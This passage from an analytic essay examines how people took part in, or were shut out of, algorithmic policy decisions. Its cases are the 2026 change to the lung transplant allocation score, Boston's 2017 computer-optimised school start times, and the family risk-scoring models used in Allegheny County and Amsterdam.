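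The February minutes of the board's executive committee describe the vote as a response to a directive from HRSA (OPTN, 2026).

### Reasons to support the change

The board had a better case than most of its critics allowed. The 2023 score had not reduced flying as its designers had promised, and even the SRTR representative agreed that surgical teams were travelling further and that this caused problems. Waiting another three to six months, as the committee preferred, would have disadvantaged the patients whom staff skipped in the meantime. The emergency rule also expires after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently, amends it or replaces it.

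Another argument concerns fairness between regions. Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, models the merging of regional waiting lists. Merging wastes fewer organs, since an organ that suits nobody nearby may suit someone further away, so in principle every region can gain. But a rule that treats all patients alike may take so many organs from regions with plentiful donors that they would do better alone. Okada therefore adjusts patients' priority until no region loses by taking part. A weight for nearness does this crudely. However, the model does not justify choosing 15% over 12%, and the board defended its vote on grounds of compliance.

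The fullest defence of the change in the public comments came from Neeraj Sinha, who had criticised it in May 2026. He works for one of the network's member institutions but wrote in a personal capacity. In June, after reading other people's comments, he wrote again on the comment page, OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. He now thought that giving distance more weight might give hospitals less reason to list patients, and keep them listed, at the most extreme stage of illness. Deaths on the waiting list might rise at first, he wrote, but over time patients might live longer from the start of their disease. He suggested that expert committees sometimes reinforce one another's mistakes, and that HRSA might have been correcting one.

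Sinha also stopped objecting to the proportional cut in the other weights, because it leaves their ratios to one another unchanged. That is true, but the cut made all of them count for less relative to distance. His argument about very sick patients is plausible, though the November simulations did not test it. It also differs from the board's justification, and the board could have considered it if it had asked for comments before voting.

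### The campaign to restore the points

In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), an American patients' charity, wrote to HRSA and the network with the support of 17 other patient groups. It asked when the public could comment, when the change would start, how the committee's advice had been taken into account, and why the board was going ahead when skipping had largely subsided. The network acknowledged the letter but had not answered its questions by the time the foundation posted an update.

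Public comment opened on 20 May, almost two weeks after the new score took effect, according to the board's May minutes (OPTN, 2026). The comment page listed the old weights as "current" and the new ones as "proposed", though a note said that some of the proposed changes were already in force. Comments closed on 3 July. The board had waited 168 days between its vote and the start of the new rule, more than three times the length of the comment period, so whatever caused the delay, it is hard to argue that the matter was too urgent for comments.

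The charity exaggerated when it called the process a break with "decades of protocol", because the network had also replaced its lung zones by emergency action in November 2017 (Lease, 2021, *Changes in Lung Allocation*). But Miriam Holman's lawsuit had left the network little time to consult in 2017, while the board had time in 2025. The network had published the 2023 score as a proposal for public comment (OPTN, *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*). Erika Lease, who chaired the lung committee in 2021, later joined 13 other directors of transplant programmes in California and Washington State in asking the network to revoke the 2026 change.

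Their letter shows how specific an objection to a formula can be. It criticised the new curve as well as the weight, and it cited an analysis that Valapour and colleagues had published in the journal *Chest* on 22 May. Even before the change, West Coast hospitals had access to about 30% fewer suitable donors than Midwest hospitals did, after adjusting for other differences. When the researchers applied the new settings, access fell in every region, and the gap between the best-placed and worst-placed hospitals more than doubled. The committee had asked for projections for remote hospitals in November but could not get them in time. These regional figures appeared two weeks after the rule took effect.

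Most of the campaign was simpler. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) offered a template letter that supporters could personalise and submit in about a minute. The letter asked the board to reverse the vote and restore the previous points and ratios. Before the deadline, the foundation reported that nearly 350 people had used its site to comment and said it hoped for more than 500. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, a professional body, also objected, arguing that the network should have shown both that the problem existed and that the remedy would work.

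Hundreds of copies of one letter show how many people cared enough to send it but add few new arguments. The template also focused on the visible number, five points, and did not mention the curve. If the board restored the old weights and kept the new curve, a patient 1,000 miles away would still lose 6.2 points relative to one 200 miles away, four times as many as before. The letter did not rule out this outcome, though the campaigners would hardly have accepted it, since they wanted the whole decision reversed.

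The weights were easy to find and quote, but working out whom they would hurt required the formulas, and preferably a simulation. Several commenters wrote as if the five points had been taken from patients with difficult blood types, antibodies or heights, but those three factors together lost only 0.83 points. A lung recipient in Iowa, whose transplant hospital was at least four hours' drive away, feared for people who live far from a major centre. However, the score measures the distance between the donor's hospital and the transplant hospital, so where the patient lives makes no direct difference.

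Some organisations accepted the aim but disputed the method. Infinite Legacy, an organ procurement organisation, supported efforts to reduce skipping but worried about its local patients, who rely on urgency points more than the national average. The University of Minnesota's lung programme told OPTN on the last day of comments that nobody had given the transplant community enough data on how much skipping affected lungs. According to minutes from OPTN (2026), a board member had asked in June for figures for each organ so the board could judge the emergency change, and HRSA's representative replied that the tools were still in development. Outsiders could therefore check the new score's arithmetic more easily than the reason for adopting it.

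LifeLink of Georgia, another procurement organisation, accepted the board's right to overrule the committee, but asked the board to acknowledge the committee's advice and explain why it had not followed it. Publishing the formula could not satisfy that request. The committee had the expertise and the patients had precise objections, but only the board could change the number, and it had voted six months before it asked the public.

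### After the comments closed

The board's July and August agendas do not list the lung score (OPTN, 2026; OPTN, 2026). In August the board was due to discuss a separate policy on out-of-sequence offers, which it planned to put out for comment in September. That policy would address skipping more directly than a distance weight does, which may weaken the case for keeping the extra five points.

The emergency rule will be difficult to judge by its results. The network plans to compile monthly figures on deaths, transplants, distance and skipping, broken down by height, blood type, region and how isolated a hospital is. But skipping had already fallen sharply before May 2026, during the monitoring plan's "increased AOOS awareness era" (AOOS stands for allocation out of sequence). A low rate afterwards could come from the new score or from the earlier scrutiny.

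The deadline favours the objectors, because the emergency rule will lapse in May 2027 and the old points will return unless the board acts again. By then the network will have allocated lungs under the new score for a year.

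## Boston's plan to optimise school start times, 2017

The transplant network's board asked for comments on the lung score only after it had voted. Boston's school district spent more than a year asking families and staff about school start times before choosing new ones. Protests still forced the district to withdraw the new times 15 days after publishing them.

### Why one school's bell affects the others

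In 2017 Boston's 125 public schools opened at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. The staggered times let one bus serve up to three schools in a morning, which mattered because the district spent more than a tenth of its $1 billion budget on transport. If a high school and two elementary schools each need ten buses and open an hour apart, the same ten buses can serve all three. If the high school then moves from 7:30 to 8:30, the district has to find ten more buses or change the start time of the school that already opens at 8:30.

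Most school start times dated from 1990. A policy from that year required groups of schools to swap slots every five years, but the district never enforced it. By 2017 about 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although American paediatricians recommend 8:30 or later for teenagers. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00, partly because many schools had lengthened their days. Parents complained that young children were walking home in the dark.

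That spring the district held a contest for computer scientists to plan its buses better. The winners were Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor at MIT, and two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin. Their routes let the district take 50 of its 650 buses off the road in the autumn and save almost $5 million. The team also worked with the district on start times.

### Penalties for every pair of schools

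Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, set out the model. Its main decision variable, *a*(S, t), is 1 if school S opens at time t and 0 if it doesn't, and every school must get exactly one time. A second variable, *z*(S, t, S′, t′), is 1 only when school S opens at t and school S′ opens at t′. The model needs pairs because the cost of opening one school at 8:30 depends on when the others open. Under each goal, every pair has a penalty *c*, and the district gives each goal a weight η. The computer looks for the timetable with the smallest total:

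total penalty = sum over all goals of [η × sum over all pairs of (*c* × *z*)]

The bus penalty is a proxy, because computing full routes for every possible timetable would take far too long. It is low when a bus could finish a trip for one school and then start a trip for another with little waiting or empty driving. The penalty for teenagers' sleep applies to high schools that start too early, and the penalty for young children applies to elementary schools that finish too late. To measure fairness, the model can square the difference between two neighbourhoods' average penalties, so a gap twice as large counts four times as much.

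In the invented example below, the high school has 600 students, and two elementary schools, Oak and Pine, have 300 each. A timetable gets one penalty point for each high school student who starts before 8:00, one for each elementary student who starts at 9:30 and so finishes after 4:00, and 50 for each bus beyond the first ten.

| Timetable | High school | Oak | Pine | Buses | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
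| Current | 7:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | 10 | 900 |
| A | 9:30 | 7:30 | 8:30 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9:30 | 8:30 | 7:30 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 8:30 | 7:30 | 9:30 | 10 | 300 |
| D | 8:30 | 7:30 | 8:30 | 20 | 500 |

Timetables A and B both score zero, so the formula provides no basis for choosing between them. A moves both elementary schools an hour earlier, while B leaves Oak's start time unchanged and moves Pine's two hours earlier. Pine's parents would certainly care which was chosen.

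Bertsimas and colleagues found that Boston's school district could reduce both early starts for teenagers and late finishes for young children "at little to no cost". That cost excluded the trouble families would have rearranging their days. The model could have included this, since limiting change from current times is the first optional goal the paper lists. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, recounts in The Regulatory Review's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change* that district officials told the school committee in a public presentation that they had prioritised other goals over "minimizing overall change in the system". The choice was explicit and public, but a parent who heard this would hardly have guessed that her son's school might open two hours earlier.

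### What happened to the survey

In autumn 2016 Boston Public Schools asked parents and staff to rate start times between 7:00 and 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7. *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), the district's presentation to the school committee, reports replies from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff. Analysts rescaled each person's ratings so that their favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite 0. The district chose to give each parent's ratings twice the weight of a staff member's. The analysts also added three imaginary parents with average opinions to every school, so that a few replies could not dominate. They then combined the ratings into a satisfaction score for any proposed timetable.

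Rescaling stops people from gaining influence by choosing extreme numbers, but it hides how much a bad time would harm each person. If two parents both like 7:15 least, it scores 0 for both, even if one would be mildly annoyed and the other would lose her job. Response rates were also lower at schools with more disadvantaged students. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that they could not establish from the survey whether richer and poorer households wanted different times for their younger children.

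The survey had little direct effect on the weights. The most popular times were between 8:00 and 8:30, but people disagreed widely even within a single school, and each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. The district's presentation quoted a parent who wanted to take parental preference "largely off the table", and the district more or less did so, although the researchers still used preference scores for schools with many special-education students.

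The district adopted broad goals that it had heard at meetings and elsewhere. It wanted later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, priority for schools with many special-education students, and savings to spend in classrooms. It also wanted these benefits shared fairly. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs among these goals, and the district chose one. Families had almost no chance to explore the trade-offs or choose among them.

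### New times for 105 schools

The plan gave 84% of the schools a new start time. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that 17 schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that the plan would free as much as $18 million for classrooms, while Goodman put the saving at up to $15 million a year.

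The existing start times favoured better-off families. High school students from poor families were more likely than others to start before 7:30. Elementary schools opened later in richer neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and average start time. The later elementary starts are harder to call an advantage, because they meant later finishes, which the plan treated as a problem for young children.

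The district also analysed start times by race, and Goodman reports the results in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). White students were the only group for whom 8:00 to 9:00 was the most common slot, and only 39% of them had it. Under the plan, about 54% of students in every major racial group would start in that hour. QUEST, a parents' group, read the same analysis very differently. Its *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times* says Black, Latino, white and Asian families would all lose starts between 8:00 and 9:00.

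The two descriptions would contradict each other if they were about the same students, but they may be about different ones, because many teenagers would have moved out of the earliest slot as younger children moved into it. According to the Boston Teachers Union, nearly half of all elementary pupils would have started at 7:30 or earlier.

### From the vote to the withdrawal

On 6 December 2017 the school committee, whose members the mayor appoints, unanimously approved a policy that committed future timetables to the district's goals. As with the vague statutes that Sunstein describes, agreeing on goals was easier than agreeing on the time for any one school. The next evening the district published the new times, due to take effect the following autumn. A petition against them had more than 4,500 signatures by Sunday morning and eventually nearly 9,000.

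Parents packed a committee meeting on 13 December, some with signs that read "Families over algorithms". About 80 people testified against the schedule. Two days later the superintendent, Tommy Chang, wrote to families that the policy was sound but that the district would reconsider the times and finalise them in mid-January. The district held ten public meetings over the following week. On 22 December, as opponents prepared to demonstrate at City Hall, Chang announced that the district would not change start times the next year.

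### Who objected, and why

Many objectors were parents of young children. Some elementary schools would have finished before 2:00, so parents would have needed childcare until they got home from work. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) cites a parent's figure of more than $700 a month for two children at one after-school programme, which is a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, wrote with other groups that parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours. Some families of high school students worried that a later finish would interfere with jobs and sport.

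Under the plan, the Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other pupils, would have opened at 7:15 instead of 8:30. One three-year-old there had a feeding tube, a walker and a nurse, and her father told WBUR that the family needed almost two hours to leave the house. The Henderson's families had overwhelmingly asked for a start between 8:00 and 8:30, and the district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile children. But special needs were only one of the model's weighted goals and could be outweighed by the others, whereas a constraint would have protected the Henderson's opening time. The district suggested that unhappy families use after-school programmes, show their employers a letter or change schools, but it did not offer to recalculate a single school's time.

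Michelle Wu, the city council president, came closest to challenging the formula itself. She proposed that no school's start time move by more than an hour from one year to the next, and she asked for a clearer account of how staggered times affected transport costs. In the three-school example, her limit would rule out A and B. The district could then choose C, with Pine's pupils still finishing after 4:00, or pay for ten more buses under D. The researchers could have added her limit to Boston's model, but the district withdrew the plan a week after she suggested it.

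### Two accounts of the failure

In one account, the model showed that the existing timetable was unfair, and a better-off minority blocked the remedy. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito recalls signing a newspaper article against the plan, then having second thoughts after meeting the MIT researchers. They showed him a photograph of the protesting parents, nearly all of them white, although white families made up only about 15% of the district. Bertsimas and colleagues hint at a similar view when they contrast an agreed objective standard with "the political whims of special interest groups".

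The record supports part of this. Poor teenagers did have worse start times, and many elementary schools in wealthy neighbourhoods would have had to change their start times more because they opened later. The MIT team also noticed that most of the critics at the committee meeting came from wealthier areas. But parents with inflexible jobs would have found it harder to attend an evening protest, so the crowd there is poor evidence of who opposed the plan.

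Civil rights groups representing the supposed beneficiaries also opposed the plan, declaring in a statement reprinted by QUEST that the decision "is not racially equitable". After the district backed down, Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times* welcomed the delay for elementary schools but still supported later starts for high schools. These groups wanted to correct the clearest unfairness in the old timetable, but objected to doing so by burdening young children and their parents.

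GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) reports that officials replied that they had to move elementary schools earlier to control transport costs. That was true of any plan that relied on reusing buses. But this plan was also supposed to save up to $18 million, so the district could probably have accepted a smaller saving in return for smaller changes.

In the other account, which Goodman favours, families had agreed to general goals and did not see the real trade-off until the timetable was finished. The order of events fits this account well, since the autumn meetings took place before anyone outside the project could look up a school's new time, and the list came out the day after the vote. It is less clear that families had agreed to anything. People who liked the idea of later high school starts had not necessarily accepted a 7:15 start for six-year-olds.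 Thousands had told the district which start times they disliked, and the district had then set most of those answers aside. One parent complained at the December meeting that "you can't ask us what we want, then do what you want", according to the Dorchester Reporter's *The algorithm method is a problem*. The district had a fair reason for not following the survey, because opening every school at 8:30 would have been extremely expensive.

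Because every school's start time affects the others, neither parents nor officials can tell what a set of goals will require until a computer has produced a timetable. Their support for the goals is therefore provisional, and they need a chance to change their minds after they see the results. The abstract of Georgia Tech's *Optimization Meets Participation*, a talk about drawing school zones, describes the same problem, in which people have limited influence because they must state their preferences before they see any feasible map. The kidney committee avoided this problem by showing patients simulated results while the rule was still a draft.

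The second account fits the record better, but earlier disclosure might not have saved the plan. Goodman accepts that the losers from a redistribution will probably object however well officials explain it, and Ito doubts that privileged families would have given up good times voluntarily. People also disagreed about what a fair plan would distribute. By the district's figures, Boston's plan spread the popular start times evenly, but it spread the disruption very unevenly, since 16% of schools kept their times while 17 moved by two hours or more in the less popular direction. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018) presents a rival model that tries to share the burden of changing start times fairly. Choosing between these ideas of fairness was a political decision that the district could have put to families before it asked for a timetable.

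### Boston and San Francisco after 2017

The protesters could stop the plan but had no way to amend it, so the old times stayed. When Chang withdrew the new times, he acknowledged that the existing schedule still contained "institutional inequities", according to WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*. He left the job six months later. In December 2018 the city council held a hearing on whether voters should elect the school committee, as Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All* recounts. A founder of one parents' group complained that the appointed committee did not seem accountable to families.

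The district kept the MIT bus routes, and by 2019 its staff were using the computer's routes as a starting point and adjusting them by hand, according to Route Fifty (2019). The change to start times was still on hold that year, when K-12 Dive covered the researchers' nomination for a prize. In September 2018, nine months after the district had dropped the plan, The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) included a simulation that let readers try out the trade-offs by varying cost, parents' preferences and students' health.

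Delarue and Martin used a different approach in San Francisco, which they describe with Zhen Lian in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. Policymakers there explored possible schedules interactively before choosing one, and the district changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports savings of more than $5 million a year. The interactive tools helped San Francisco's officials understand what they were choosing. Boston's officials had also been able to understand their choice, but a Boston parent with a child due at school by 7:15 would have needed access to such tools as well.

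## Risk scores for families in Allegheny County and Amsterdam

Boston's parents could organise against the new timetable because they all saw it on the same evening. Families that a government scores for risk are more isolated, and some never learn that they have a score. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, built a model to help decide which families to investigate for child neglect. Amsterdam built one to select welfare applications for investigation. Both governments consulted outsiders first. In Amsterdam these included welfare recipients, who told the city to stop.

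### What the Allegheny score predicts

State law requires Allegheny County to investigate every report of child abuse, but lets it dismiss less serious reports, most of which allege neglect. Since August 2016, hotline staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which of these less serious reports to investigate. The tool draws on county records of child welfare cases, jail, juvenile probation and mental health treatment, and gives a score from 1 to 20. Staff make more than 80 such decisions a day, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), and could not make sense of all the available records for each one.

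The score reflects the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) that the county wanted an outcome that was common enough to predict and independent of its own staff. It thought removal qualified because a judge decides, and lawyers represent the parents, the child and the county. This is only partly convincing, because judges see the families that county caseworkers have investigated and brought to court, so the outcome still depends on what county staff do.

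The first version also predicted whether someone would report a child again after the county had dismissed the first report. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) explains why the second version left out this target. Children could get high scores because relatives in a custody dispute kept calling about the same issue. Racial imbalance was greatest at the reporting stage, so a model that predicted reports tended to over-represent Black children. Hotline staff also found that many high-scoring cases did not seem to need an investigation.

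The developers trained the second version only on children whom the county had investigated, 45,801 of the 82,211 records. The model therefore forecasts what officials will do after an investigation, not what would happen to the child without one. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". A parent relying on that description would not know that the county used removal as a proxy for harm.

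Vaithianathan and colleagues tested the proxy against hospital records. Children in high-risk referrals had 1.46 times the odds of later treatment for an abusive injury, compared with other referred children. The developers also looked at cancer, which a measure of neglect should not predict, and reported no strong link. But among non-Black children, those in high-risk referrals had 1.68 times the odds of cancer and 1.60 times the odds of abusive injury. The cancer estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that the score may partly reflect poor health or something else besides maltreatment.

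### One score for the whole household

Each score from 1 to 20 covers 5% of the children in the old test records, so a child who scores 18 or more is in the riskiest 15%. Staff see the highest score in the household, or a label based on it, rather than a score for each child. Under the rules the county described in 2024, a score of 18 or more in a household with a child under 16 triggers a "high-risk protocol", which makes investigation the default. If every child scores 12 or less and is at least seven years old, the default is to dismiss the report. Supervisors can override either default.

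Using the highest score makes larger families more likely to cross the threshold. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one child scored 18 or more would be 15% for a family with one child and 39% (1 − 0.85³) for a family with three. Siblings' scores are related, so the real increase is smaller. Even so, the second version put 24% of all referrals in the high-risk group.

The county says it originally set the threshold to identify as many children as possible who were at risk of fatal or near-fatal injuries. That aim alone would justify investigating everyone, so the county must also have judged how many needless investigations it could accept. In 2019 the low-risk default covered only households where every child was at least 12 and scored below 11, about 4% of referrals. The county has since lowered the minimum age to seven and included scores of 11 and 12. This changed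 which families it would normally not investigate, but did not require a new model.

| | Version 1, August 2016 | Version 2, November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Removal, and a new report after dismissal | Removal only |
| Data removed | | Public benefits and most mental health details |
| Data added | | Birth records and the current allegation |
| Default decision | "Mandatory" investigation at high removal scores, which supervisors could override | High-risk protocol, with a low-risk protocol added later |

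The developers dropped the public benefits data because its format had changed, and most of the mental health data because agencies had begun to classify diagnoses differently. Both reasons were technical, though a critic who saw the changes might think the county had accepted an objection to scoring people for poverty or illness. A later version included mental health diagnoses again.

### Six meetings and an ethical review

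The county held six meetings about the project. Three early meetings were with important outside groups and funders. The other three were open community meetings, and the county invited more than 30 organisations to them, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. The county says that feedback from the meetings influenced the project throughout, but in its account of them it does not name a feature that changed as a result.

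The county also commissioned two ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, to review the design before launch. Their report, published in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Ethical Analysis* (2019), responds to two papers by the tool's developers. They found the tool ethically appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than existing practice. The county agreed, and the department's *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019) endorses their view that not using the most accurate tool would itself be ethically troubling.

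But a more accurate forecast of removals is an ethical improvement only if removal is a good enough proxy for danger and the resulting investigations do more good than harm. The ethicists did warn that the county would wrongly stigmatise some families, though they thought the fair comparison was with the mistakes staff already made. The county withholds the score from investigators and the courts partly to limit that stigma.

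Outside groups told an evaluator hired by the county that they felt positive about the tool, but participants in a later study by Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) mostly did not. The researchers held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Participants said that the tool widened surveillance, that the money spent on it would do more good if families received it, and that affected families should have more say. In its 2024 paper, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarised these concerns and wrote that they "did not appear justified". It pointed out that nobody had shown the participants evidence that such tools reduced racial gaps. That is a fair reply to the claim that the tool increased discrimination, but it does not address how else the county might have spent the money.

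Even the staff who used the tool had trouble understanding it. The developers published the variables and their weights in an appendix, and in an early survey 89% of hotline staff said they understood the data sources. But Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022) later found that staff did not know which facts the model used or how much each counted. Some ran the tool again with slightly different details to work out what changed the score.

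### Choices that looked technical

In 2023 researchers from the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group argued in *The Devil is in the Details* that several apparently technical choices in the tool's design were really policy decisions. The developers themselves had called one cutoff for selecting variables "rather arbitrary". The county had given the researchers the tool's weights and nearly the same records that the developers had used to build its second version.

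Their best example is the household score. They imagine a family whose children, aged 5, 10 and 15, score 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the five-year-old, but the family goes into the high-risk group because the eldest scored 18. When the researchers scored children individually, most scores went to fairly similar shares of Black and non-Black families. Under the household rule, 33% of Black households counted as high-risk, compared with 20% of other households, a gap that family size did not explain.

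The researchers also questioned the model's use of facts that a family can never change. A stay in the county jail remains on a parent's record permanently, whatever the charge and whether or not it led to a conviction. To test whether such facts were useful, the researchers retrained the model without them. They measured accuracy by how often a child whom a court later removed from home scored higher than a child who stayed. Accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 73.7%. Removing juvenile probation records had the same small effect, although 27% of Black households had such a record, compared with 9% of other households.

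If two models are almost equally accurate, accuracy gives the county little reason to prefer the one that uses a teenager's probation record, so the choice depends on what people think is fair to hold against a family. But removing these permanent marks would have helped less than the criticism might suggest. Among referrals that listed five or more people, the racial gap in recommended investigations fell only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points without them.

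The analysis supports Abebe and colleagues' argument in one respect, because nobody could have run the same test on a hotline worker's instincts. But finding these choices in a model the county had used for years took specialists with access to individual records. The ACLU was on the invitation list for the county's meetings, but a chance to discuss the project was much less useful than the data needed to test the model.

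### The county's answer and the tool's status

The researchers asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when they published. In its 2024 paper, the county responds to critics in general by pointing to results. Its strongest evidence is a study since published in a journal as *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Before the tool, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. The tool reduced that gap by about 3 points, and the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or 48%.

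Two of the study's three authors helped to develop the tool, and the study compares periods before and after its launch, so other changes could have contributed to the results. For removals, the authors got a similar result with a comparison group made up of abuse reports that the county must always investigate. An evaluation that the county commissioned goes further, with a summary in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) describing "suggestive evidence" that the gap in removals had disappeared.

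Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that the racial gap in investigations would have been 20 percentage points if staff had followed the score every time, but staff used their judgement and reduced it to 9. The county objected that the team's data differed from the data its own analysts had used. The team repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), and the main findings held. These findings are compatible with those of Rittenhouse and colleagues, although the two seem opposed, because Cheng's team compared staff using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with staff who had no tool. Together, the results suggest that county staff's ability to overrule the score is an important safeguard.

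Neither result settles the complaints about disability. The Associated Press reported in Fortune (2023) that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against disabled people. A lawyer filed a complaint for a couple, the Hackneys, and filed or helped with claims for two other families involving mental illness and addiction, according to the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*. The ACLU's researchers had found that a record of mental health treatment for the alleged perpetrator could raise an otherwise identical child's score by up to three points. People who paid for private treatment would not have such a record.

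The county's web page still describes the tool as part of its screening work. Rittenhouse and colleagues treat the third version, which they date to July 2019, as the latest, but the ACLU's researchers called the model in use when they received their data in July 2021 "2.1". Even specialists with the county's cooperation used different names for its models, which makes it hard for a family to find out which rules applied to them.

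### Amsterdam asks its welfare recipients

Amsterdam began its project after a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The city wanted a fairer way to choose which welfare applications to investigate, and called its model Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the model, and MIT Technology Review published the investigation as *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city gave the reporters its documents and several versions of the model.

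Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out nationality, gender, age and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict which new applications were likely to contain errors or fraud. They chose a model that shows how much each fact adds to an applicant's score, so a caseworker could see the reasons for it.

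In autumn 2021 officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates. After three meetings the city had reduced the number of variables and dropped age, but the council still objected to the whole project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and considered it disproportionate to check every applicant with an algorithm. The council then stopped taking part.

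### Correcting the bias, and the pilot

The city carried on and tested the model for bias in 2022. Smart Check was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and it wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which governments rarely do. The caseworkers erred in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

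To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data so that past cases with errors counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. In the standard version of this technique, a case's weight is the share of cases that would have its combination of nationality group and error status if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually have it. The figures below are invented.

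| | Past investigations | Cases with an error | Weight of each error case | Error cases after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western nationality | 400 | 240 (60%) | 0.8 | 192 (48%) |
| Western nationality | 600 | 240 (40%) | 1.2 | 288 (48%) |

Non-Western applicants were the subject of 40% of these investigations, and 48% of all the investigations found an error. If the error rate were the same for both groups, 40% × 48%, or 19.2%, of the cases would be non-Western applicants with an error. The actual share is 24%, so each of these cases gets a weight of 19.2 / 24, or 0.8. A similar adjustment to the cases without errors keeps each group's total weight the same.

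Reweighting makes the data more accurate if it compensates for caseworkers having searched non-Western applicants' files harder. But if those applicants made more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, it hides a real difference in order to treat the groups more equally. Reweighting also balances only the groups that someone selects. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could treat migrant women unfairly even if it treated migrants fairly overall.

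In the city's tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and it seemed more accurate than the caseworkers. The city listed the model in a public register of algorithms and began a live pilot in spring 2023, in which caseworkers reviewed the same applications. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only shortly before the pilot began.

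After nearly 1,600 applications, Smart Check had failed to meet its main aims. It flagged more people than the existing process, though the city had hoped for fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. It now wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Some of this reversal could be chance, since wrongly flagged people were a small part of a small pilot, but the city could not be confident that the model did not discriminate. Some of the team wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for outside consultants.

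### The case against consultation

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, argued in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that officials use the word "participation" for very different things. She ranked participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens held. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials manage people. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because citizens may speak but officials still decide. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens real power. Allegheny's meetings were informing or consultation. Amsterdam's Participation Council was probably on the placation rung, where citizens get a formal seat as advisers but officials remain free to ignore them.

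Recent critics apply this argument to AI. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues (2022) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look legitimate. They distinguish participation as work, such as labelling data, from participation as consultation and participation as justice, which requires a lasting relationship and a share of power. In *Power to the People?*, Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022) also worry that organisations will co-opt participation, but they describe cases in which it worked, including that of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that kept control of the recordings its community gave to build speech recognition.

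Fernando Delgado and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 80 papers for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* and found that most projects were consultative. Many relied on proxies, such as a charity's staff speaking for the people it serves. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) found deeper participation across 131 projects, many of which communities led or helped to design. This is partly because he included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions. Even in these projects, people most often helped define the problem, evaluate the system or oversee it. They less often helped develop or train the model, although developers settle details such as Allegheny's permanent marks during development.

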